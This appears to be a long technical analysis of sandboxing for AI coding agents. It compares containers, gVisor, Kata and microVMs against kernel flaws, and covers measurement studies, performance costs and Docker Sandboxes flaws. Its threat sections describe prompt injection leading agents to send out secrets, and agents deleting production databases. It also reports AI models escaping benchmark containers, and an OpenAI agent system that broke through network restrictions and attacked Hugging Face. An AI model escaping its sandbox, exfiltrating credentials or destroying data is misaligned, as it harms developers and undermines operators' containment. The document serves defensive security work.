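The third test is less reassuring than Red Hat suggests. A fully privileged container normally has every capability already, including those the exploit tried to get through a namespace. If Rickerd's container had them, an attacker might have been able to change the exploit to skip the step that SELinux blocked. Google Cloud similarly warns that, for one of the Dirty Frag flaws, its standard seccomp filter stops programs from creating the namespace, but a container that already has NET_ADMIN is still exposed.

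According to Google Cloud's bulletins, Copy Fail affected ordinary containers on both of the company's main types of cluster. Fragnesia affected only customer-managed clusters running Ubuntu, not those running Google's own operating system. Google Cloud says that none of these flaws affected GKE Sandbox. The default restrictions on containers were therefore quite effective against some flaws in this family but nearly useless against Copy Fail, and an operator couldn't have known in advance which kind would come next.

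Google employees called containers a weak security boundary in 2018. In its 2026 bulletins, Google Cloud advises customers to use GKE Sandbox and not to rely on containers as a security boundary at all. It gives the reason that "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". Google has an interest in promoting GKE Sandbox, but the time it took to provide fixes gives the advice some support. Google Cloud listed fixed versions for Copy Fail four days after its first bulletin on the flaw, but took more than six weeks to do so for Dirty Frag.

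### Flaws that would give a different ranking

Copy Fail and its relatives are all flaws in the Linux kernel. gVisor and Kata keep the contained program away from most of the host's kernel code, so these flaws test both designs where they are strongest, but don't test the Sentry, the virtual devices or KVM.

A table for the flaw that Bombo reported in Kata's shared-folder service would show nearly the opposite results, because a default Docker container has no such service to attack. Ranking the designs by that flaw alone would make Docker look safer than Kata, but it would be as unreliable as ranking them by Copy Fail alone.

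Other flaws take effect before the sandbox exists. In June 2026, Google Cloud published a bulletin about several flaws in containerd, including one that could let a crafted image run a command on the host. Google Cloud notes that containerd processes the relevant image settings on the host before it starts gVisor, so the Sentry cannot block the command. An attacker needed permission to create pods, which makes these flaws most serious for companies that let customers run their own images.

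The number of flaws in this family is also weak evidence of how often a new kind of escape will appear, because the discoveries weren't independent. After researchers found one mistake in how the kernel handled cached files, they looked for the same mistake in neighbouring code and kept finding it.

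## What measurements say about exposure and cost

A ranking based on one flaw is unreliable, so some researchers have tried to measure how much of the host each design exposes, regardless of which flaws are found. Their results are hard to interpret, partly because the same measurement can refer to the host's kernel in one design and a guest kernel in another.

### Five sandboxes on one server

The most detailed recent measurements come from *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It compares five products for running AI-generated code, each installed on the same physical server with default settings. Three use virtual machines, the fourth is gVisor, and the fifth is the self-hosted version of Daytona, which runs ordinary containers with runc.

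The researchers ran two jobs 100 times each in every product: a light one that printed text and a heavy one that started Python and loaded two data-analysis libraries. They recorded which system calls reached the host's kernel by watching the virtual machine monitor for the virtual machines, the Sentry for gVisor, and the container itself for Daytona. They also tried to use 14 risky kernel features from inside each sandbox and checked 28 places where details of the host might leak.

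| Product | Design | Different host system calls, heavy job | Calls the seccomp filter allows | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details leaked, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 8 | Not known, but 32 of 33 threads have a filter | 12 | 1 |
| E2B | Firecracker | 13 | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun, a small monitor | 25 | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 41 | 84 | 5 | 2 |
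| Daytona | runc | 62 | No filter | 11 | 10 |

The host calls follow the order expected from the designs. Firecracker used the same 13 kinds of call for both jobs because the monitor does much the same work whatever the guest runs.

But these jobs were harmless. Python needed 62 different system calls in Daytona, and a hostile program in the same container could have tried all the others. The filter column is a better guide to what an attacker could do, although an attacker has to take over Firecracker or the Sentry before making even the permitted calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 361 calls that Docker's default filter always allows in version 29.5.2. Their list covers several types of processor, so the number on any one machine is smaller.

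Daytona's row doesn't represent default Docker because it starts its containers in privileged mode. An operator can't restore the seccomp filter or AppArmor profile without changing Daytona's source code.

Most of Daytona's ten leaks came from sharing a kernel. They included the kernel's version, which helps an attacker choose an exploit, and the serial numbers of the server's disks, which would let a program recognise the same machine later. gVisor leaked only the host's memory size and the product name stored in its firmware.

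### Why a virtual machine can score worse than a container

Past exploits have used each of the 14 risky features, which include io_uring, user namespaces and the kernel's keyring. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted a feature as reachable if the kernel passed the request to the code responsible for that feature. By this count, the Cloud Hypervisor product did worse than the privileged container, with 12 reachable features compared with 11.

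When a program in a virtual machine uses io_uring, the guest kernel normally handles the request, so a flaw in that kernel's io_uring code gives an attacker control of only the guest. In Daytona, the same flaw would be in the host's kernel. Access to io_uring therefore doesn't show that the virtual machine is weaker.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute E2B's fairly low score to Firecracker's strict seccomp filter. This seems wrong, because the filter restricts the monitor on the host, and the contained program's system calls never pass through the filter. The score more likely depends on how E2B configured its guest kernel.

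At least one of the 12 features in the Cloud Hypervisor product affects the host. Programs in the guest can open a working KVM device, which should let them start virtual machines of their own. The host's KVM then has to run extra code to support one virtual machine inside another. The researchers only sent the device a few queries and didn't try to start a virtual machine.

A rough estimate for default Docker suggests that the count is a weak way to compare different designs. In Daytona, only the three device files on the list were out of reach. Docker's default restrictions would also block io_uring, new user namespaces, the keyring calls, the performance-measurement call, `clone3` and mounting, and they make the kernel settings under /proc/sys read-only. That would remove seven of Daytona's 11 features and leave at most four, compared with five for gVisor. Nobody has run this test, but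 if the estimate is right, default Docker would have the lowest count in the table, even though only it and Daytona send the program's calls straight to the host's kernel.

The count is more useful for comparing two configurations of the same design. By this count, privileged mode probably exposes at least seven risky features that default Docker blocks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and they refuse to combine their results into an overall ranking.

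### Bottomley's measure

Frazelle's doubts about gVisor rested partly on measurements by James Bottomley, a kernel developer then at IBM. Edge (2018), in *Measuring container security*, reports on a talk in which Bottomley complained that people argued about containers and virtual machines without any numbers. He proposed estimating the risk from the kernel code that all the containers or virtual machines on a host share:

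```
expected flaws = lines of host-kernel code used × flaws per line
```

Suppose a program uses 90,000 lines of the host's kernel in a container and 75,000 in a virtual machine, and the kernel has one flaw in every 10,000 lines. The container then exposes 9 flaws and the virtual machine 7.5, a difference of 20%. If the kernel has twice as many flaws, the container exposes 18 and the virtual machine 15, which is still a difference of 20%. Bottomley therefore left out the flaw rate and compared only the amount of code.

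This comparison works only if flaws are spread evenly through the code. If the code that the virtual machine uses has half as many flaws per line, the virtual machine exposes 3.75 flaws and the container exposes 2.4 times as many. Bottomley suspected that the type of interface mattered more than the number of lines, since attackers have often exploited some system calls and never found a way to exploit others.

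In practice, Bottomley counted kernel functions rather than lines. Across three applications, Docker used roughly 10–30% more of them than Kata did. gVisor did worse than most of the alternatives, which Bottomley blamed on the many system calls made by the Go runtime. Nabla, IBM's own sandbox, did best. Bottomley openly said he had designed it to do well on this measure because he knew that a claim to beat hypervisors would get press attention.

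The applications were well behaved, so the test had the same weakness as the 2026 one. But it led Bottomley to notice that Kata was using the host's kernel in an unexpected way and to ask an intern to investigate. The intern crashed the host's kernel from inside a Kata container, through the file-sharing interface that Kata used at the time.

### The 2020 comparison of Firecracker and gVisor

Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) made the same measurement in more detail in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*. They ran processor, network, memory and file tests for ten minutes each and recorded which of the host kernel's 806,318 lines executed.

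| Configuration | Lines of host-kernel code run at least once |
|---|---|
| Directly on the host | 63,163 |
| Firecracker | 77,392 |
| Ordinary container | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 91,161 |

The two stronger sandboxes, Firecracker and gVisor, both used more of the host's kernel code than a program running with no isolation. Firecracker, for example, needs KVM, which an ordinary program never uses. Compared with the ordinary container, Firecracker used about 15% less kernel code, and gVisor used 566 more lines, a difference too small to matter.

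gVisor's result is surprising because the Sentry handles most system calls itself. It still has to get memory, files and network access from the host, however, and each of these involves much of the same kernel code as in a container. What changes is how often that code runs and who chooses the input. In the memory test, the container called one of the kernel's main memory functions more than a million times and gVisor called it 5,382 times, because the Sentry asks for memory in large blocks and divides them up itself.

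Control over the input matters most to an attacker. A program in a container chooses the arguments of its own system calls, but a program in gVisor doesn't have the same control over the Sentry's calls. The line count doesn't reflect this difference in exposure.

A more basic problem is that measurements of normal use leave out kernel code that ordinary programs don't use, and attackers often look there first. None of the four tests had any reason to use the kernel's encryption sockets, so the faulty code behind Copy Fail would have added nothing to any row of the table. Yet a program in a default container could reach that code, while a program in gVisor couldn't.

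The 2020 result refutes the simple claim that adding a second kernel means the host's kernel is no longer involved, but it doesn't show that gVisor is as exposed as a container. Anjali and colleagues say their tests give only a hint about security.

By contrast, Firecracker's filter allowed 36 system calls in 2020 and gVisor's allowed 53, far fewer than Docker's. Both numbers have since grown by more than half, to 55 and 84 in the 2026 study. The change that let gVisor's Sentry open files directly probably accounts for some of its increase.

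### Counting vulnerabilities

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also counted the flaws published over the 24 months to May 2026: two in Firecracker, two in Cloud Hypervisor, three in gVisor, four in runc and about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 kernel flaws between the start of 2026 and late September, and concluded that containers are no longer a security boundary.

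The first kernel count averages fewer than 150 flaws a month, and the second more than 600. Part of the gap may be a real increase, since people now use AI models to search the kernel for flaws. But the totals also change later. Andronchik and Lokhmakov saw the count for May 2025 rise from 28 to 86 within six weeks as the US vulnerability database caught up.

Neither total is comparable to gVisor's three or Firecracker's two. The kernel's developers give a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security, even if nobody has shown how to exploit the bug. gVisor's developers normally request one only when a flaw crosses the sandbox boundary. A team that followed the kernel developers' practice would have a much longer list, even though its software would be no less safe.

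Many kernel flaws are also out of a container's reach, because they are in drivers for hardware that the host doesn't have or because they need privileges that the container lacks. Cybernews describes one that an AI system found in 2026, in networking code written for IBM mainframes. A reorganisation of the kernel had made the code usable on ordinary PCs and servers, so the flaw was no longer limited to mainframes. An attacker still needs the NET_ADMIN capability on the host, which neither Docker nor Podman grants by default.

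The kernel's total includes flaws that threaten virtual machines, because KVM is part of Linux. Cybernews reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found four flaws in KVM, one of which earned a bounty. Comparing the whole kernel with Firecracker therefore counts KVM's flaws against containers but not against Firecracker, although only Firecracker normally exposes KVM.

A fair comparison would set the kernel flaws that a default container can reach, plus those in runc, against the flaws in Firecracker, KVM and the host code that Firecracker uses. The container would very probably still have more flaws, but the ratio would be far smaller than 3,500 to two. Depthfirst itself found a kernel flaw that lets attackers escape from containers, and said in September that the latest Ubuntu release still had no fix.

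A count of zero can be just as misleading. libkrun, the monitor in microsandbox, had no published flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it out of their ranking because they also found no automated bug testing in its source code and no published study of it, so the count is probably zero because few people have looked for flaws.

For an operator, the age of the installed version may matter more than any of these totals. In May 2026, arrakis still installed a 471-day-old version of Cloud Hypervisor that lacked fixes for two serious flaws. Self-hosted E2B had kept the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days, and for at least 44 of those days it lacked an available fix for a flaw that might allow an escape. Daytona, which had the weakest isolation, was up to date because it gets runc from Docker. gVisor's users were better off still, because fixes for four recent flaws had shipped five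 to fifteen months before the flaws became public.

### What stronger isolation costs

Stronger isolation usually makes programs run slower or use more memory, but the amount varies too much between programs for a single percentage to be of much use. The table gives the main published results. The 2020 figures are from Anjali and colleagues, and the 2026 figures are from *Caging the Agents*, which describes AI agents running under gVisor at a healthcare company.

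| Cost | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure calculation, 2020 | Same as the host | Same as the host | Same as the host |
| Network round trip, 2020 (host: 146 microseconds) | 149 | 319 | 371 |
| Data rate on a 10 Gbit/s link, 2020 | Slightly below the host | 0.8 Gbit/s | Same as the host |
| Opening a network connection, 2026 | Baseline | 2–5 milliseconds more | No figure |
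| Reading files from start to end, 2026 | Baseline | 20–40% overhead | No figure |

The 2020 results are now mainly of historical interest because gVisor has since changed how it opens files and which platform it uses by default. Its developers had made its networking about nine times as fast in the year before the test.

**Start-up.** *Firecracker* (2020), a paper by Firecracker's developers, reports that a virtual machine reached application code in less than 125 milliseconds. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives a similar figure, "low hundreds of milliseconds", but takes it from an earlier source. Kata will normally take longer than the virtual machine monitor alone, because it also starts its agent and creates a container inside the guest.

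An eighth of a second is a long delay for a job that takes 50 milliseconds, the example *Sandlock* (2026) uses to argue for a lighter kind of sandbox, but it's about 0.02% of a ten-minute session. The sandbox may not be the slowest part of starting up. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times for AI agents' sandboxes to the libraries and datasets that have to be loaded first, and an ordinary container has to load those too.

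Published comparisons can exaggerate the difference between containers and virtual machines. Gurramkonda and colleagues point out that some compare a fully prepared container with a virtual machine that has to boot from scratch.

**Memory.** The Firecracker paper reports less than 5 MB of overhead per virtual machine. The memory the operator assigns to the guest matters far more. In the 2026 study, the default guest had about 0.5 GB in E2B and microsandbox, and about 19 GB in arrakis. These are limits rather than amounts in use, but they determine how many sandboxes an operator can safely run on one host.

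gVisor slows every system call it intercepts, so the total delay depends on how often a program makes them. In the 2020 memory test, gVisor was the slowest option when the program allocated memory in small pieces, but became competitive when it allocated large ones. At the healthcare company, each network connection took up to 5 milliseconds longer, which didn't matter because the agents then waited between half a second and three seconds for an AI model to answer.

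In 2020, Firecracker wrote files much faster than the host, but only because it did not ensure that the data reached permanent storage. gVisor's file performance has a worse reputation than the study by Anjali and colleagues supports. The magazine of USENIX, the computing association, reported that they had found gVisor "much slower" at opening and writing files. In their paper, they call it only "a bit slower" for small files and give no timings for opening files.

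### A build that opens many small files

The measurements don't cover how build tools perform under gVisor, which many developers need to know. Compilers and package managers open thousands of small files, and Sandlock's developers single out build tools as programs that have performance and compatibility problems under gVisor. They are promoting an alternative, but their concern makes sense given how gVisor works.

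Suppose a build opens 50,000 files and makes four system calls for each, to look the file up, open it, read it and close it, for a total of 200,000 calls. If gVisor added 20 microseconds to each call, the build would take four seconds longer. The 20 microseconds is an assumption, and the true figure varies with the platform and the type of call.

A four-second delay adds about 7% to a build if the compiler needs a minute of processor time, and few people would notice. But if nothing has changed since the last build, the tool may only check the files and finish in two seconds. The same delay then makes the build take three times as long, and a developer who runs it every few minutes will notice.

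Neither result can be predicted from the healthcare company's 20–40% overhead. Reading a large file from start to end takes one `open` call and a series of large reads, so opening the file adds little to the total time. In the build, opening files may take most of the time.

With Kata, how quickly files open depends on where they are stored. The guest may have to send the host a request for each file it opens in a folder shared from the host. If the files are on the guest's virtual disk instead, the guest kernel can open them itself and often has them in memory already. Copying the source code into the virtual machine before the build could therefore save more time than switching to a different virtual machine monitor.

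The best way to find out is to time the real build several times under each runtime, including a build with no changes. The comparison should exclude the first run under each runtime, because it also includes the time the host takes to read the files from disk.

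## What a container backend gives a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that lets an AI model work on a software project by reading and editing files and running commands. These commands include builds, tests and package installations, whose speed under gVisor and Kata is hard to predict. By default, many agents run them directly on the developer's computer. A container backend is an option to run them in a container instead.

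For many developers, the realistic alternative to a container is no isolation rather than a virtual machine. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Fewer than 40% of those 68 ran their agents in any kind of sandbox. He recruited respondents from his own contacts and university course, and treats the result as anecdotal.

Agents usually ask for permission before they run risky commands, and a sandbox makes it more reasonable to turn these prompts off. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* tells Claude Code users to skip all prompts only when the whole program runs inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar sandbox. Without the prompts, the sandbox has to limit the damage from the agent's mistakes as well as from attacks.

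### What four agents offer

The table compares Google's Gemini CLI, the open-source agent OpenHands, Nous Research's Hermes Agent, and Claude Code in a development container (a container that a code editor manages). It draws on Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, OpenHands' Docker guide, Nous Research's *Security* and Anthropic's *Development containers*.

| | Gemini CLI | OpenHands | Hermes Agent | Claude Code's development container |
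|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container software | Docker, Podman, LXC or gVisor | Docker | Docker | Docker |
| Shared folders | The current folder, writable | Folders the user chooses; the old launcher shares the current folder | By default, Hermes's own folders for the workspace and root's home | The project folder, writable |
| Network | No container default stated | No default stated; the host's network is an option | No restriction described | Open, unless the user adds a firewall |
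| Credentials inside | Not stated | Not stated | No host environment variables by default, but users and add-ons can pass some in | Claude Code's own login |
| gVisor setting | Yes, on Linux | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Maker's claim | "Reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks" | "Reduces risk" | "The container itself is the security boundary" | "Substantial protections", but only for trusted repositories |

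Docker gives containers network access by default, so an agent's container can normally reach the internet unless the agent's maker or the user changes this. OpenHands has an option to use the host's network, intended for people who run it behind a web server. This option also lets the agent connect to services that are meant to be reachable only from the host itself.

Google describes gVisor as the "strongest isolation available" in Gemini CLI, but users have to select it by name because the program doesn't detect it automatically. The other three agents start containers through Docker, so an administrator who sets gVisor as Docker's default runtime should be able to use it with them too, though users would have to test this combination themselves.

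Where the agent runs affects which credentials are at risk. Claude Code runs inside its development container, along with its login token. With Hermes's Docker backend, the agent stays on the host and sends each command to a container, according to Nous Research's *Hermes Docker Setup*. The key for the AI model can therefore stay outside the container. Claude Code also has a built-in sandbox that works without containers, but it restricts only the commands the agent runs, not its file-editing tools. Anthropic considers this sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work.

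Hermes applies much of Gravi's hardening automatically. It drops all capabilities except three, which allow changing file ownership and ignoring file permissions, and it prevents programs from gaining privileges. It also limits the container to 256 processes and, by default, 5 GB of memory.

Nous Research relies on this container more than the other makers rely on theirs. Hermes normally checks commands against a list of dangerous patterns and asks the user about any match, but it skips these checks when it uses a container. Nous Research's reason is that destructive commands inside a container "can't harm the host". This is a reasonable assumption about accidents if the user hasn't shared important folders with the container, but a kernel exploit could still harm the host.

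Some of the skipped checks also have little to do with the host. They include checks for database commands that delete whole tables, and the database may be on another machine. If the container has the database password, the agent can delete the data as easily from inside the container as from outside. Hermes still enforces users' own rules for blocking particular commands in containers.

### Four threats

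The next table compares the designs on a Linux machine, assuming that each gives the agent the same folders, network access and credentials.

| Threat | Default container | Rootless container | gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | Protects files outside the shared folders | Same | Same | Same |
| Injected instructions that send out secrets | Protects only the secrets kept outside | Same | Same | Same |
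| Malicious package | Protects the rest of the host, but not shared files or credentials | Same | Same | Same |
| Deliberate attack on the kernel | Stops it only if the container can't reach the flaw | Much the same for kernel flaws, but better against runtime flaws | Usually stops it, unless the attacker can take over the Sentry first | Usually confines it to the guest |

The second kernel helps a lot against the last threat but hardly at all against the first three, which mostly involve actions the operator has allowed, such as writing to a shared folder or opening a network connection.

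### A mistaken deletion

If an agent deletes the wrong directory in a container, the developer's other projects and personal files are safe unless the developer shared them with the container. The project isn't safe, because the agent needs write access to it. Git normally keeps a project's history in the project directory, so the agent could delete that as well.

A second copy of the project prevents most of this damage. The developer can give the agent a separate clone, or push the work to a server before starting. The copy on the server is safe only if the agent lacks the credentials to change it.

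*Coding Agent Horror Stories* (Raina and Singh, 2026), a series on Docker's blog, describes earlier cases in which agents wandered into home directories and deleted production databases. It attributes the damage in each case to the agent "having more reach than it needed". Docker sells a sandbox for agents, so it has an interest in these stories. Sharing fewer folders and using credentials with fewer permissions would also reduce an agent's reach in an ordinary container, so the explanation doesn't favor virtual machines in particular.

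### Instructions that send out secrets

AI models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from other text they read. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, bug report or source file and hopes the agent follows them. For example, the attacker might instruct the agent to find passwords and send them to the attacker's server.

The agent can leak data without attacking the kernel, by reading a file it is allowed to read and sending the contents over an ordinary connection. Prasakis therefore separates protecting the host from protecting the data inside the sandbox. Replacing runc with gVisor or a virtual machine protects the host better, but protecting the data still depends on the network settings.

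The most reliable protection is to keep secrets out of the container. Anthropic advises against sharing SSH keys or cloud credential files and recommends tokens that expire soon or work for only one repository. Hermes passes in no environment variables from the host by default, but it automatically forwards any that its add-ons, called skills, declare they need. Nous Research warns that code in the container can read and send out any variable the user forwards.

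A firewall that allows only certain destinations also helps. Anthropic's example development container includes one, but the container needs the NET_ADMIN and NET_RAW capabilities to set it up. Exploiting several recent kernel flaws required one of these capabilities, so the firewall makes data theft harder but may make a kernel attack easier. Anthropic's container runs Claude Code as a non-root user, which limits this risk as long as the agent can't become root. Users can avoid the trade-off by filtering traffic outside the container, and Anthropic says they can leave out its firewall if they have their own network controls.

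An allowlist can't stop every leak, since an approved website may accept uploads from anyone. If the agent runs inside the container, the allowlist also has to include the AI provider. Anthropic points out that the prompts and the files Claude reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox.

Attackers can also look for flaws in the software that restricts the network. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent system that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get past its network restrictions and reach the internet, then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

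### A malicious package

An agent may install a package that an attacker has tampered with, or one whose name the model invented and an attacker then registered. The package's code can run during installation or the next build, with access to everything the agent's commands can reach. If the agent runs under the developer's own account, that includes the SSH keys and every other project. A container limits that access to the shared folders, the network and the credentials inside the container.

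This is a large improvement, but the package could still change a build script that the developer later runs on the host. It could also add a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments. Hooks are easy to miss because Git doesn't list them among the project's changes.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which restricts a program without a container, blocks writes to the project's hooks and to shell start-up files. On Linux, it doesn't protect repositories that the agent creates during the session. A container with an ordinary writable project folder doesn't block writes to the project's hooks, so the developer should check the hooks and scripts before using the project on the host.

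Hermes uses one container for as long as its process runs, even when the user starts a new conversation. A malicious package from one task could therefore still be there during the next, when the user may have shared different files. Starting each untrusted task in a new container with an empty workspace avoids this.

### A deliberate attack on the kernel

A malicious package or an injected instruction can also start an attack on the kernel. As with Copy Fail, gVisor or Kata may then protect a host that a default container would leave exposed. A root process that escapes a rootless container still has the developer's permissions.

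SandboxEscapeBench is a March 2026 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, AI models escaped its containers through known misconfigurations but didn't solve its kernel-level tasks. The escapes McCune and Dinaburg reported later that year suggest this limit didn't last long, although they were individual cases, not repeats of the benchmark.

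A developer who uses an agent on familiar code and keeps the host's kernel up to date is probably more likely to lose data through one of the first three threats than through a flaw in the kernel. Kernel flaws matter more to someone who lets agents work unattended on strangers' repositories.

### Containers on a Mac or on Windows

The objection about the shared kernel is weaker on a Mac or on Windows, where Docker Desktop runs all its Linux containers in one virtual machine. Prasakis notes that container sandboxes on a Mac always need a virtual machine, whether from Docker Desktop, Podman or a similar tool called Colima.

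Running an agent in a default container there already puts a second kernel between the agent and the computer's own operating system, whereas the same Docker command on a Linux server doesn't.

However, that virtual machine protects the computer's operating system better than it protects the developer's other containers, because the containers all share its kernel. An agent that exploits the kernel may be able to take over a database in another container or read the source code of a different project. It could probably also reach any folder that Docker Desktop shares with the virtual machine, even if the developer gave the agent only one.

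An attacker might not need to exploit either kernel. A 2025 flaw in Docker Desktop, CVE-2025-9074, let containers connect to the Docker daemon's control interface over an internal network, even when nobody had shared the daemon's socket with them. A malicious container could then start other containers and, Docker warned, access the user's files. On Windows, it could in some cases mount the computer's drive with the user's privileges, according to *CVE-2025-9074* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

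The flaw was exploitable even if the user hadn't opened the daemon to the network, and Enhanced Container Isolation, a hardening feature for Docker's business customers, didn't prevent it. Docker fixed the flaw on 20 August 2025 in Docker Desktop 4.44.3.

Docker Desktop also connects containers to the host in other ways. In April 2026, Docker fixed two flaws that let a container run code on the host. Both were in Docker Model Runner, which runs AI models locally, in components that use Apple's graphics hardware. Mac users with an unpatched version could have been exposed even if the container ran inside a virtual machine, because Model Runner accepted requests from inside the virtual machine.

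### Docker's move to microVMs

Docker Sandboxes is a separate product for running agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. In January 2026, Docker's *Advanced configurations* still described the agent as running inside a container. If the agent needed to build images or start containers, the developer could share the host's Docker socket with it, although this risked letting the agent escape the container.

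According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, Docker now gives each agent its own microVM with a private copy of Docker inside. The agent can use this copy to start containers, which solves the earlier problem of needing access to the host's daemon. Coding agents often need Docker for tests, so the private copy may be as useful as the stronger separation.

Agents run without permission prompts by default. Docker's product page claims that there is "no path back to the host", which is too strong even when everything works as intended. If the developer shares a project folder directly, its files stay on the host and the agent can change them. Docker's *Architecture* says that supported agents also share a store of skills (instructions and tools that agents load) unless the user opts out. Every such agent can write to this store, so a compromised agent in one sandbox might influence an agent in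 another. Developers can reduce the risk to their project files by having the agent work on a clone.

At least three flaws in Docker Sandboxes became public in 2026, and none of them required an escape from the virtual machine:

- In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) described a gap in the network restrictions. Docker limited which websites a sandbox could contact but didn't apply the same limits to name lookups.
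- In August, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) reported that a program in the sandbox could write to a host folder that the operator had shared as read-only.
- CVE-2026-136998, which Docker fixed on 30 November, could expose the developer's credentials.

The November flaw was in a part of the design meant to protect credentials. Docker Sandboxes stores the real API keys outside the virtual machine, so code inside it can't steal them by reading a file or an environment variable. When the agent contacts a service such as GitHub or OpenAI, a proxy on the host adds the key to the request.

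Developers can also install kits, configuration files that give an agent its tools, network rules and credentials. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which internet addresses could receive each key. On later runs, however, it checked that the developer had approved the service but didn't check the address, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report. An attacker who controlled an update to the kit could therefore have made the proxy send a real key to another server. The developer would have seen no new request for approval, and the log would have shown an ordinary permitted connection.

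Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential. PCQuest reports that it affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, from version 0.43.0 until the fix in 0.55.0. The published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. PCQuest advises users to upgrade, review the permissions of third-party kits and replace any keys that may have leaked.

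The proxy was still safer than putting the keys in the sandbox. An attacker could use this flaw only by changing a kit the developer had already approved, while any malicious package or injected instruction can steal a key from an environment variable. But even a proxy without flaws doesn't stop an agent from misusing a credential where it is valid. An agent with permission to delete a GitHub repository can delete it through the proxy without seeing the token, so developers need to limit what each token allows.
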